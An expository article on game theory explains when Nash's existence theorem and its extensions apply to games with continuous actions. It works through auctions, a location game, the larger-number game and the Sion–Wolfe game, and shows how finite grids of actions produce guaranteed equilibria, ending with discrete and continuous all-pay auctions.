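# Approximating games with continuous actions by finite grids: when Nash's theorem helps and when it misleads

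## What is a game with continuous actions, and what does Nash's theorem prove?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. In 1950, John Nash published one of its basic theorems, which concerns finite games, where finitely many players each have finitely many actions. If players may choose their actions at random, every such game has an equilibrium, meaning a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing only their own.

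In a continuous-action game, at least one player chooses from a continuum of actions. For example, a firm may set any price, a shop may open at any point along a street, or a bidder may offer any sum up to the limit of his funds. Economists study many such games. Nash's theorem does not cover them because they are not finite, and some have no equilibrium. Economists often allow only finitely many of the original actions, such as bids in whole cents, and treat an equilibrium of the resulting finite game as an approximate solution of the original. How reliable this approximation is depends on which steps of Nash's proof still work when the actions form a continuum.

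### Players, actions and equilibrium

A game consists of a list of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. A pure strategy is a single action played with certainty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and players randomise independently. A profile is a list of strategies, one per player.

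When players randomise, each cares about his expected payoff. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, write player i's expected payoff from a mixed profile s as

u_i(s) = Σ u_i(a) × s_1(a_1) × … × s_n(a_n),

where the sum runs over every combination of actions a, and s_j(a_j) is the probability with which player j takes his part in that combination.

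Matching Pennies is about the smallest useful example, and *Equilibrium in Non-Cooperative Games* (Shapiro, 2013) works it out in full. Two players each put down a penny. Player 1 wins the other's coin if the faces match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser could always have won by turning his coin over.

Suppose instead that Player 1 shows heads with probability p and Player 2 shows heads with probability q. Heads gives Player 1 an average payoff of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and tails gives him 1 − 2q. His expected payoff is therefore (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and Player 2's is the negative of that. If q = 1/2, Player 1 averages zero whatever he does, and the same is true of Player 2 if p = 1/2. Neither can gain by changing when p = q = 1/2, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. If q were above 1/2, Player 1 would always show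 heads, and Player 2 would then do best by always showing tails, which contradicts q being above 1/2. The other cases fail in the same way.

An ε-equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. It is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. If Player 1 shows heads with probability 0.55 while Player 2 tosses a fair coin, both average zero. Player 1 cannot improve, but Player 2 could average 0.1 by always showing tails, so 0.1 is the smallest ε for which this profile is an ε-equilibrium.

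In an equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability earns him the same expected payoff, and no unused action earns more. Otherwise he would move probability to the better action. Checking an equilibrium therefore only requires comparing pure actions, one at a time.

### Nash's theorem and its proof

Nash's theorem states that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, gave a short proof using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof using Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem. A fixed point is a point that a rule for moving points leaves in place.

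Both proofs need two ideas from analysis, compactness and continuity. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of points in it has a subsequence that closes in on some point of the set. The bids from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set, but removing 1 makes the set non-compact, since the bids 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... close in on 1, which is no longer permitted. A function is continuous if, whenever its inputs close in on a limit, its values close in on the value at that limit. The weight of a parcel is a continuous function of the amount of sand poured into it, but the postage is not if it jumps once the parcel reaches two kilograms.

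The proof using Kakutani's theorem begins with the set of all mixed profiles. A player with k actions has a mixed strategy made up of k probabilities that add up to one. With two actions the possible mixtures form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. Each of these sets is compact and convex, where convex means that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The set of profiles combines one such set per player and has both properties too. The number of actions must be finite for this argument because a bounded set that contains its own boundary is always compact when it has finitely many coordinates, but not always when it has infinitely many. If a player could choose any whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on, the sequence of strategies "play 1 for certain", "play 2 for certain" and so on would never approach any mixed strategy, so the set of mixed strategies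 would not be compact.

Finiteness also makes expected payoffs continuous, which is the use of finiteness that matters most for auctions. In a finite game, the expected payoff is a finite sum of payoffs weighted by products of probabilities. This is a polynomial in the probabilities, so it is continuous whatever numbers are in the payoff table. A player who switches from one action to another always moves a whole unit of probability, however similar the two actions look, so a large difference in payoff between them does not make the expected payoff discontinuous.

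When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player with a finite list of actions always has a best reply, because at least one action gives the highest payoff. If several actions share the highest payoff, every mixture of them does equally well, so the set of best replies is convex. In Matching Pennies, Player 1's best reply is p = 0 when q is below 1/2 and p = 1 when q is above 1/2. At q = 1/2, every p from 0 to 1 is a best reply, and these values join the two parts of the graph.

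The best replies also have a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of profiles converges to a profile P, and a sequence of best replies to those profiles converges to a profile Q, then Q consists of best replies to P. This is true because "this strategy does at least as well as that one" is an inequality between continuous functions, and such an inequality still holds in the limit.

Kakutani's theorem applies here. If a rule assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the rule has a closed graph, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. In the game, that point is a profile in which every strategy is a best reply to the others, so it is an equilibrium.

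The 1951 proof replaces the set of best replies with a single adjusted profile. For each player i and action a, let φ be the amount by which a would beat the player's current expected payoff, or zero if it would not. The new probability of a is

(old probability of a + φ for a) ÷ (1 + the sum of φ over all of i's actions).

In Matching Pennies, if p = q = 3/4, player 1 averages 0.25. Heads would earn him 0.5, so φ for heads is 0.25 and his new p is (0.75 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.8. Player 2 averages −0.25 and tails would earn him 0.5, so φ for tails is 0.75 and his probability of heads, q, falls to 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43.

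The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. Any fixed point must be an equilibrium. Among the actions a player uses, at least one earns no more than the player's average payoff, so its φ is zero. The rule can leave that action's probability unchanged only if the denominator is 1. In that case every φ for the player is zero, so no action earns more than the player's current average.

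Brouwer's theorem can also be proved by finite approximation. Jiang and Leyton-Brown cut the simplex (the segment, the triangle or its higher-dimensional version) into small cells and label each corner of a cell with a coordinate that the rule does not increase. Sperner's lemma, a counting result, guarantees at least one cell whose corners carry all the labels. As the cells shrink, compactness gives a limit point for these fully labelled cells. Because the rule is continuous, it increases no coordinate at that point, and since the coordinates always add up to one, none can fall either, so the rule leaves the point fixed. Without continuity, the labels on the small cells would not constrain what the rule does at the limit point.

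Nash also proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. If the players are interchangeable, this means that some equilibrium has them all using the same mixed strategy, which is useful for auctions among identical bidders. The proof applies the same adjustment rule to the symmetric profiles alone. These profiles form a compact convex set, and the rule maps that set into itself.

Neither proof gives a method for finding the equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) points out that the existence proof is nonconstructive, and the dynamics Nash used in it do not converge to an equilibrium.

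### Auctions and the jump at a tie

Auctions are the standard example of continuous-action games with discontinuous payoffs. Klemperer (1999) lists four basic types. Two use open bidding, with the price rising in one and falling in the other. The other two use sealed bids, so they are easy to write as games in which everyone acts at once.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid (Lucking-Reiley 2000, *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*). Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid instead. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays his own bid. Economists use it to model contests such as lobbying, where the losers do not get their money back.

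Each format also needs a tie-breaking rule, which determines who wins, or how the bidders share the prize, when the highest bids are equal. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder, his only rival has bid $4, and a coin toss settles ties. His expected payoff is as follows.

| Format | Bids $3.99 | Bids $4.00 (tie) | Bids $4.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | $0 | $3.00 | $5.99 |
| Second-price | $0 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
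| All-pay | −$3.99 | $1.00 | $5.99 |

Raising a tied bid by any amount, however small, increases the chance of winning from one half to one. In the first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 and faces a rival bid of $4 earns $3 on average by bidding $4, but almost $6 by bidding slightly more. In the first-price and second-price auctions, this jump in payoff is half the difference between the item's value and the tied bid, so it is zero when the two are equal. In the all-pay auction, the jump is always half the item's value, because the bidder pays whether or not they win.

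The jump can also make the step in Nash's proof that supplies a best reply fail. If any bid is possible in the first-price auction, $4.01 is worse than $4.005, which is worse than $4.001, and no bid is best. If the rules allow only whole cents, $4.01 is the best reply.

Such jumps are also common outside auctions. In *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, Reny (2020) gives the examples of a firm that loses its customers when its price rises above the lowest competing price, and a politician whose position shifts just enough to push a vote total past the winning threshold. He notes that neither Nash's theorem nor Irving Glicksberg's 1952 extension of it applies in these cases.

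### Mixed strategies over a continuum

Glicksberg extended Nash's theorem to games with a continuum of actions. If each player's set of actions is compact and the payoffs are continuous in the actions, an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 1*, presents the closely related Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in pure strategies if the sets of actions are also convex and each player's payoff never falls and then rises again as he moves in a straight line through his own actions. Nash's theorem follows from it if one treats the mixed strategies of a finite game as the actions of a new game. Wolitzky warns that many important games, including auctions and contests, have discontinuous payoffs.

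Extending Nash's argument to a continuum of actions requires a definition of when two mixed strategies are close. The usual choice is weak convergence. A sequence of probability distributions converges weakly to a limit if the average of every continuous function under those distributions converges to its average under the limit. Under this definition, the set of mixed strategies over a compact set of bids is also compact, so the part of Nash's proof that relies on compactness still holds.

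A bidder who always bids 1 − 1/n is playing a point mass at 1 − 1/n, a distribution with all its probability on that one bid. As n grows, these point masses converge weakly to a point mass at 1. For example, the average squared bid is (1 − 1/n)², which tends to 1.

Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 2, his rival bids exactly 1, and a coin toss breaks ties. If he bids 1 − 1/n, he loses and earns 0. If he bids 1, he ties and earns (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 on average. So as n grows, his bids converge to 1 but his payoff stays at 0, although a bid of exactly 1 earns 1/2. If he instead approaches from above, with bids of 1 + 1/n, his payoff tends to 1, which also differs from 1/2.

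In a finite game with bids of 0.999 and 1, switching from one to the other is as large a change of strategy as switching between any other two actions. Under weak convergence, the same switch is small, so continuity depends on whether the two bids give similar payoffs.

Strategies that spread probability over many bids can also converge weakly. If a bidder picks each of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1 with equal probability, the strategy converges weakly, as n grows, to picking uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The average of any continuous function of the bid converges to its average under the uniform strategy, but the average of a discontinuous function may not. For example, the bid is a rational number with probability one for every n, but with probability zero under the uniform strategy.

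### Private information

Bidders usually do not know what the item is worth to their rivals. A Bayesian game models this by giving each player a type, which represents his private information, and beliefs about the other players' types. A strategy specifies what the player does for each type he might have. According to Wolitzky, we can require strategies to be optimal before players learn their types or actions to be optimal afterwards, and the two requirements are equivalent when every type has positive probability.

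What a type contains depends on the object for sale. An auction's outcome depends partly on whether bidders value the object differently or in the same way (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020*, 2020). With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to him, whatever the others know. A painting he wants for his own wall is close to this case. With interdependent values, the item's worth to one bidder depends partly on what other bidders know, as with drilling rights when each company has made its own geological survey.

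Nash's theorem covers a Bayesian game if it has finitely many types and actions. A bidder with three possible values and 101 possible bids has 101³, or 1,030,301, pure strategies. If his value can be any number in an interval, he has infinitely many pure strategies, even with only 101 possible bids.

Private information also makes possible a more awkward jump, in which both players' payoffs drop at once. When two firms compete on price, one firm's profit rises when the other's drops, because the customers one firm loses go to the other. Reny constructs a first-price auction where both payoffs drop. Two bidders have independent private values, uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, and a coin toss settles ties. Each bids 1 − 1/n if his value is at most 2, and 1 if it is higher.

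A bidder with a low value, which averages 3/2, wins only if his rival's value is also low and he wins the coin toss. He wins with probability 1/4, and his average surplus when he wins is 1/2 + 1/n. A bidder with a high value, which averages 5/2, always beats a low-value rival and beats a high-value rival half the time. He wins with probability 3/4, and his average surplus when he wins is 3/2. Low and high values are equally likely, so the expected payoff is 5/8 + 1/(8n), which tends to 5/8 as n grows.

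In the limit, both bidders bid 1 whatever their values. Each then wins half the time with an average surplus of 1, so his expected payoff is only 1/2. At every finite n, a high-value bidder bids 1/n more than a low-value one and always wins against him. In the limit their bids tie, and the coin toss gives the item to the low-value bidder half the time.

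## Why can such a game have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies?

A game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as Glicksberg proved in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952). Ky Fan published a similar result the same year. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) traces the theorem back to Jean Ville, who proved it in 1938 for two-player zero-sum games in which each player picks a number from 0 to 1. In a zero-sum game, such as Matching Pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss.

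Suppose a chaser and a runner each pick a point from 0 to 1, and the chaser pays the runner the distance between the two points. No pair of points is an equilibrium, because the chaser would rather move to the runner's point if the points differ, and the runner would rather move away if they coincide. But the distance is a continuous function of the two points, so a mixed equilibrium must exist by Glicksberg's theorem. One equilibrium is for the chaser to pick 1/2 and the runner to pick 0 or 1 with equal probability. The chaser then pays 1/2 on average whichever point he picks, and the runner cannot get further than 1/2 from the middle.

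Glicksberg's proof follows the Kakutani argument for finite games, using weak convergence to define closeness between mixed strategies. Kakutani's theorem covers only sets with finitely many coordinates, but a mixed strategy over an interval needs infinitely many. Because the set of mixed profiles is compact, Glicksberg can choose finitely many profiles such that every profile in the set is close to at least one of them. The mixtures of these chosen profiles form a set with finitely many coordinates, so Kakutani's theorem gives a profile in it that is close to one of its own best replies. As the allowed distance shrinks to zero, compactness gives a limit profile, which is an exact equilibrium because the best replies have a closed graph.

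If payoffs are discontinuous, or the set of actions is not compact, the theorem does not apply. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium but still have a mixed one. In a two-player all-pay auction where any bid is possible, for instance, no pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium, but a pair of mixed strategies is. Other games have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies.

### A game with approximate equilibria only

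Khan and colleagues describe a location game in which the payoffs jump at a single point. Customers are spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1, and each goes to the nearer of two shops. Licensing rules confine firm 1 to the stretch from 0 to 0.8 and firm 2 to the stretch from 0.8 to 1. If firm 1 opens at x and firm 2 at a different point y, firm 1 gets the customers up to the midpoint, a share of (x + y)/2, and firm 2 gets the rest. If both open at 0.8, each gets half.

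When firm 2 is at 0.8, firm 1 gets 0.75 of the customers by opening at 0.7 and 0.795 by opening at 0.79. At 0.8 its share drops to 0.5.

This game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Suppose it had one, and let m be firm 2's average position and p the probability that firm 2 opens at exactly 0.8. If firm 1 opens at some x below 0.8, its expected share is (x + m)/2, which rises with x and approaches 0.4 + m/2. If firm 1 opens at 0.8, its expected share is 0.4 + m/2 − 0.3p, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0.8 whenever firm 2 also opens there.

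If p is positive, there is no equilibrium because firm 1 has no best reply. Opening at 0.8 is worse than opening slightly to the left, and every point to the left is worse than another point slightly nearer to 0.8. If p is zero, firm 1's only best reply is 0.8, so it must open there with certainty. But firm 2 would then get half the customers by opening at 0.8 and less than 0.2 of them anywhere else, so p would have to be 1, which contradicts the assumption that p is zero.

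The game does have an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. If firm 1 opens at 0.78 and firm 2 at 0.8, firm 1 gets 0.79 of the customers. Firm 1 can increase its share by moving closer to firm 2, but the share always stays below 0.8, so it gains less than 0.01. Firm 2 gets 0.21 and would lose customers by moving right. For a smaller ε, firm 1 can open closer to 0.8.

As ε shrinks, both positions in these profiles converge to 0.8 and the shares converge to 0.8 and 0.2. But when both firms are at 0.8, each gets a share of 0.5, and firm 1 could gain almost 0.3 by moving slightly to the left. Some timing games, in which players choose when to act, and some competitions for a majority also have approximate equilibria but no exact one, according to Khan and colleagues.

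### The larger-number game

In a game that Abraham Wald published in 1945, two players each name a positive whole number, and the larger number wins. *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games* (Holzman, 2025) analyses a version in which player 1 wins ties, but the argument works under any tie rule.

Whatever mixed strategy player 1 uses, his probabilities for 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to one, so very large numbers must be very unlikely. Suppose he names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If player 2 names 8, player 2 wins whenever player 1's number is 7 or less, which happens more than 99% of the time. By naming a larger number, player 2 can get his chance of winning as close to 100% as he likes. Player 1 can do the same against any mixed strategy of player 2.

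The game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/2. In every profile, the two players' chances of winning add up to one, so at least one player wins at most half the time. That player could raise his chance to almost one by naming a large enough number.

Holzman describes the problem in terms of who has to commit first. The lower value of the game is the most player 1 can guarantee himself if he must announce his mixed strategy, though not the number it will produce, before player 2 chooses. The upper value is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 if player 2 must announce first. (Sometimes a player can get as close as he likes to these values without reaching them.) John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal in every finite zero-sum game, and this common number is the value of the game. In the larger-number game, measured by player 1's chance of winning, the lower value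 is 0 and the upper value is 1, the widest possible gap.

The set of whole numbers is not compact. If both players could also name infinity, and infinity beat every whole number, then both naming infinity would be an equilibrium.

Holzman also shows that this example is typical of win-lose games, which always end with one winner and one loser. The lower and upper values agree in such a game and in all the smaller games made by deleting some of the players' actions exactly when none of these games is a copy of the larger-number game. So every win-lose game without a value contains a copy of the larger-number game, in which each player can always outdo the other. But a game can contain such a copy and still have a value, because its other actions may offer the players something better.

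Making the set of actions compact does not guarantee an equilibrium if payoffs can jump. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) mentions an early example by Ville in which two players try to outbid each other with numbers from 0 to 1. The rules make 1 strictly worse than another choice, so nobody would use it. That leaves the numbers below 1, which have no largest member, so the argument that the larger-number game has no equilibrium applies again.

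### The Sion–Wolfe game

Ville's example depends on a rather artificial penalty for the highest bid. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a zero-sum game on compact sets that has no such penalty and still has no value. A maximiser picks a number x from 0 to 1 while a minimiser picks a number y from 0 to 1. The minimiser then pays the maximiser

K(x, y) = 1 if y < x or y > x + 1/2,

K(x, y) = 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,

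K(x, y) = −1 if x < y < x + 1/2.

The minimiser therefore wants his number to be larger than the maximiser's, but by less than 1/2.

The game is a contest over two battlefields, of a type called a Colonel Blotto game. Each commander has one unit of force to divide between the battlefields. The maximiser sends x to the first and 1 − x to the second. The minimiser sends y and 1 − y, and already has half a unit at the second. The larger force wins each battle, and a commander scores 1 for each win, −1 for each loss and 0 for each tie. If y is between x and x + 1/2, the minimiser wins both battles and the maximiser scores −2. If y is below x or above x + 1/2, each commander wins one battle and the maximiser scores 0. K is the maximiser's total score plus 1, and adding this constant doesn't change either commander's incentives.

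Suppose the maximiser picks 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. The table shows his payoff against every choice by the minimiser.

| Minimiser's y | x = 0 | x = 1/2 | x = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The maximiser can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/3, so the lower value is at least 1/3. The minimiser can limit his average loss by picking 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7.

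| Maximiser's x | y = 1/4 | y = 1/2 | y = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Between 0 and 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 1/4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2/7 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |

The maximiser never averages more than 3/7, so the upper value is at most 3/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither player can guarantee a better result, so the lower value is exactly 1/3 (about 0.33) and the upper value is exactly 3/7 (about 0.43).

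The lower value is at most 1/3 because the minimiser can hold any mixed strategy of the maximiser to an average of 1/3 or less. If the maximiser picks a number below 1/2 with probability 1/3 or less, the minimiser can reply with 1. Only numbers below 1/2 give the maximiser a positive payoff against 1, so he averages at most 1/3. If he picks a number below 1/2 with probability greater than 1/3, the minimiser can reply with a number just under 1/2, close enough that the maximiser's number is still below it with probability greater than 1/3. The maximiser gets −1 when his number is below the minimiser's and at most 1 otherwise, so his average is less than 1/3.

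For the upper value, suppose the minimiser had a mixed strategy that limited the maximiser's expected payoff to some number below 3/7. Let a be the probability that the minimiser's number is below 1/2, b that it is exactly 1/2, c that it is strictly between 1/2 and 1, and d that it is 1.

- Picking 1 earns the maximiser 1 − d, so d must be greater than 4/7.
- Picking 0 earns him at least c + d − a, so a − c must be greater than 1/7.
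- Picking a number just under 1/2 earns him as close as he likes to a − b − c + d, so b must be greater than 2/7.

Together, a, b and d would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

Both proofs rely on a number just under 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart explain that the outcome depends on which player can get closer to 1/2 while staying below it. No number below 1/2 is closest to it, so whoever sees the other's mixed strategy first can always get closer. Restricting the players to a finite grid changes this, because one of the grid's points below 1/2 is the closest.

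The gap between 1/3 and 3/7 rules out an equilibrium. For any pair of mixed strategies, the minimiser has a reply that holds the maximiser to 1/3 or less, and the maximiser has replies that earn him 3/7 or come as close to it as he likes. So the minimiser can gain by deviating if the maximiser's average payoff is above 1/3, and the maximiser can gain by deviating if it is 1/3 or less.

The same reasoning rules out ε-equilibria when ε is small. In an ε-equilibrium, the maximiser's average payoff would have to be at most 1/3 + ε and at least 3/7 − ε. This is possible only if ε is at least 1/21 (about 0.048), half the gap between 1/3 and 3/7.

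Stef Tijs proved a general version of this result in 1977. As Aspect and Ewerhart report it, a two-person zero-sum game has a value if and only if it has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. The argument about the gap proves one direction. For the other, suppose the game has a value v. The maximiser can choose a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least v − ε/2, and the minimiser can choose one that holds the maximiser's payoff to at most v + ε/2. When they play these strategies, neither can gain more than ε by deviating.

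The location game fits this pattern. The two firms' shares always add up to one, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without affecting any decision. The game's value, measured as firm 1's share, is 0.8. Firm 2 can hold firm 1 below 0.8 by opening at 0.8, and firm 1 can guarantee almost 0.8 by opening just to the left of that point. But firm 1 has no strategy that guarantees the full 0.8, so the game has a value but no equilibrium.

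### Discontinuous games that do have equilibria

Discontinuous payoffs make these failures possible, but most changes to the Sion–Wolfe game remove the failure without removing the discontinuities. Aspect and Ewerhart vary the force the minimiser has stationed at the second battlefield. The game has a value of 1/3 when that force is between 1/2 and 1, and a value of 1/2 when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, but no value when it is exactly 1/2.

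Suppose the minimiser has 0.6 units stationed there. In one equilibrium, the maximiser then picks 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, while the minimiser picks 0.59 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. In the original game, the maximiser could pick a number just under 1/2 that beat the minimiser's lower number and still earned 1 against his choice of 1. With 0.6 units stationed, any number between 0.59 and 1 beats 0.59 but gets −1 against 1, which the minimiser picks twice as often, so the race to outbid disappears.

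The lack of an equilibrium also depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the minimiser won every tied battle in the original game, K would be −1 wherever it is now 0. The maximiser could then choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, the minimiser could do the same with 1/2 and 1, and neither could improve on the average payoff of 0.

In 1999, Philip Reny published an influential set of conditions for separating harmless jumps from harmful ones. One condition, payoff security, requires that each player can guarantee almost his current payoff even if the others change their strategies slightly. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, used the Sion–Wolfe game to show that a game can meet this requirement in pure strategies but fail it in mixed ones.

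If the minimiser plays a pure strategy, the maximiser always has a reply that earns 1 against that number and every number near it. For example, he can pick 1 against 1/2, or 0 against 1. But suppose the minimiser picks 1/2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5. The maximiser then averages 3/5 by picking 0. If the minimiser replaces 1/2 with a number slightly below it, which is a small change under weak convergence, picking 0 earns only 1/5. Randomising does not protect the maximiser either. Whatever mixed strategy he uses, a small enough shift of this kind holds him to about 2/5 or less.

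Many auctions have equilibria despite the jump in payoffs at a tie, although some do not. In a second-price auction with private values, it is an equilibrium for each bidder to bid what the item is worth to him. His bid affects whether he wins but not the price he pays if he does, so bidding higher could only win him the item at a price above its worth to him, and bidding lower could only lose him the item at a price he would gladly have paid.

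A first-price auction can have an equilibrium in which the bidders tie. If two bidders each value an item at $10 and both know this, it is an equilibrium for both to bid $10. Each earns nothing, but a lower bid would lose and a higher bid would win at a price above the item's value. Because the tied bid equals the item's value, a bidder's payoff does not jump when they break the tie by bidding slightly more.

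## How does a grid of actions produce a guaranteed equilibrium?

Proving that a discontinuous game has an equilibrium can be hard, and some of these games have none. Restricting the players to a finite grid of actions avoids the problem, because Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, however much its payoffs jump. The construction has four steps.

1. Choose finitely many of the original actions for each player. Most authors use an evenly spaced grid, such as bids in whole cents, but any finite set will do, and different players may have different sets.
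2. Give every combination of these actions the same payoffs as in the original game.
3. Fix the tie-breaking rule. Bidders who choose from a continuum may tie with probability zero, in which case the rule hardly matters. On a shared grid, ties are common.
4. Apply Nash's theorem to the resulting finite game.

The location game has no equilibrium when the firms can open anywhere in their stretches of the street, but it has one if both must open at a multiple of 0.1. Suppose firm 1 opens at 0.7 and firm 2 at 0.8. Firm 1 gets 75% of the customers, and would get only 50% at 0.8 or 70% at 0.6. Firm 2 gets 25%, and would get only 20% at 0.9. This is an equilibrium because the grid excludes the points between 0.7 and 0.8, where firm 1 would get more customers.

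A game with no highest action also needs a cap. If the players in the larger-number game may name only the numbers from 1 to M, both naming M is an equilibrium. The cap creates this equilibrium, and the original game has nothing like it.

Every grid game has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed, and a symmetric game has a symmetric one. An auction is symmetric only if the bidders have the same permitted bids, have the same values (or the same chances of each value) and are treated equally in ties, so a rule that gives every tie to bidder 1 removes the guarantee of a symmetric equilibrium. Nash's theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium or a unique one, and finding any equilibrium can be computationally hard.

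### An all-pay auction with whole-number bids

Suppose two bidders in an all-pay auction both know that the prize is worth N ticks to each of them. Each bids a whole number of ticks and pays his bid whether he wins or loses, and a coin toss settles ties. Dziubiński and Jahn (2023), in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, found every equilibrium of this auction and of the version where the bidders value the prize differently. When the values are equal, most of the answer follows from comparing neighbouring bids.

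Let p_k be the probability that the rival bids k. A bidder who moves from k to k + 1 pays one more tick. If the rival bids k, he now wins instead of tying, and if the rival bids k + 1, he now ties instead of losing. Either change raises his chance of winning by one half, so the move is worth N(p_k + p_{k+1})/2 ticks on average. A bidder who uses both bids must find them equally good, which means that this benefit equals the extra tick he pays:

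p_k + p_{k+1} = 2/N.

If N = 4, the probabilities of neighbouring bids must add up to 1/2. So if a is the probability of bidding 0, the probabilities of bidding 0, 1, 2 and 3 are a, 1/2 − a, a and 1/2 − a. These add up to 1 for any a, so a can be any number from 0 to 1/2. The table shows how each bid does against a rival who follows this pattern.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected payoff in ticks |
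|---|---|---|
| 0 | a/2 | 2a |
| 1 | 1/4 + a/2 | 2a |
| 2 | 1/2 + a/2 | 2a |
| 3 | 3/4 + a/2 | 2a |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Every bid from 0 to 3 earns 2a, and no higher bid earns more. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to follow the pattern, even if they use different values of a. Each bidder's payoff depends on his rival's a and not on his own. He earns one tick, a quarter of the prize, if his rival bids only 0 and 2 (a = 1/2), and nothing if his rival bids only 1 and 3. Dziubiński and Jahn show that there are no other equilibria and that any equilibrium strategy for one bidder forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

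None of these equilibria is pure. The best reply to a bid of 0 is 1, to 1 is 2, and to 2 is 3. Against a bid of 3, a bidder's highest possible payoff is zero, from bidding 0 or 4. If he bids 0, his rival would rather bid 1, and if he bids 4, his rival would rather bid 0.

For odd N, the equilibrium that uses every bid from 0 to N − 1 is uniform. When N = 4, the bids form two pairs, 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and each pair has total probability 1/2 for any a. When N = 5, one bid is left over. Each pair has total probability 2/5, so the remaining bid must have probability 1/5, and the condition on neighbours then gives every bid probability 1/5. A bid of 0 wins only if the rival also bids 0 and loses the coin toss, so the expected payoff is N × (1/N) × 1/2, or half a tick. According to Dziubiński and Jahn, the uniform equilibrium is the only one for odd N from 3 upwards.

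So an auction for a prize of 400 cents has a continuum of equilibria, while an auction for 401 cents has just one. This difference comes from breaking ties with a coin toss. If bidder 1 instead wins every tie, raising a bid from k to k + 1 helps bidder 2 only when bidder 1 bids k, so indifference requires p_k = 1/N for each bid separately. The same reasoning applies to bidder 1, and bidding uniformly from 0 to N − 1 is an equilibrium for both, whether N is odd or even. On average, bidder 1 earns one tick and bidder 2 earns nothing. *Nash equilibria in all-pay auctions with discrete strategy space* (Li, 2017) likewise found that under a one-sided tie-breaking rule, the equilibria no longer depend on whether the prize is odd or even.

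The one-sided rule does not make the equilibrium unique. Bidder 2 can move some or all of the probability he puts on 0 to a bid of N, which also earns him nothing, and bidder 1 still has no reason to change. Otsubo (2015), in *Nash Equilibria in a Two-Person Discrete All-Pay Auction with Unfair Tie-Break*, found one symmetric equilibrium and a continuum of asymmetric ones. In some of the asymmetric equilibria, the bidder who loses ties is more likely to win the prize. For example, bidder 2 wins with probability 5/8 if he bids uniformly from 1 to 4 and bidder 1 bids uniformly from 0 to 3.

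### The same auction with continuous bids

*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) showed that the two-bidder auction has exactly one equilibrium if the bidders can bid any amount. Each bidder picks a bid uniformly between 0 and the value of the prize, v. A bid of x then wins with probability x/v, so it brings in x on average and costs x, and both bidders expect to earn zero. They tie with probability zero, so a different tie-breaking rule would not change this equilibrium.

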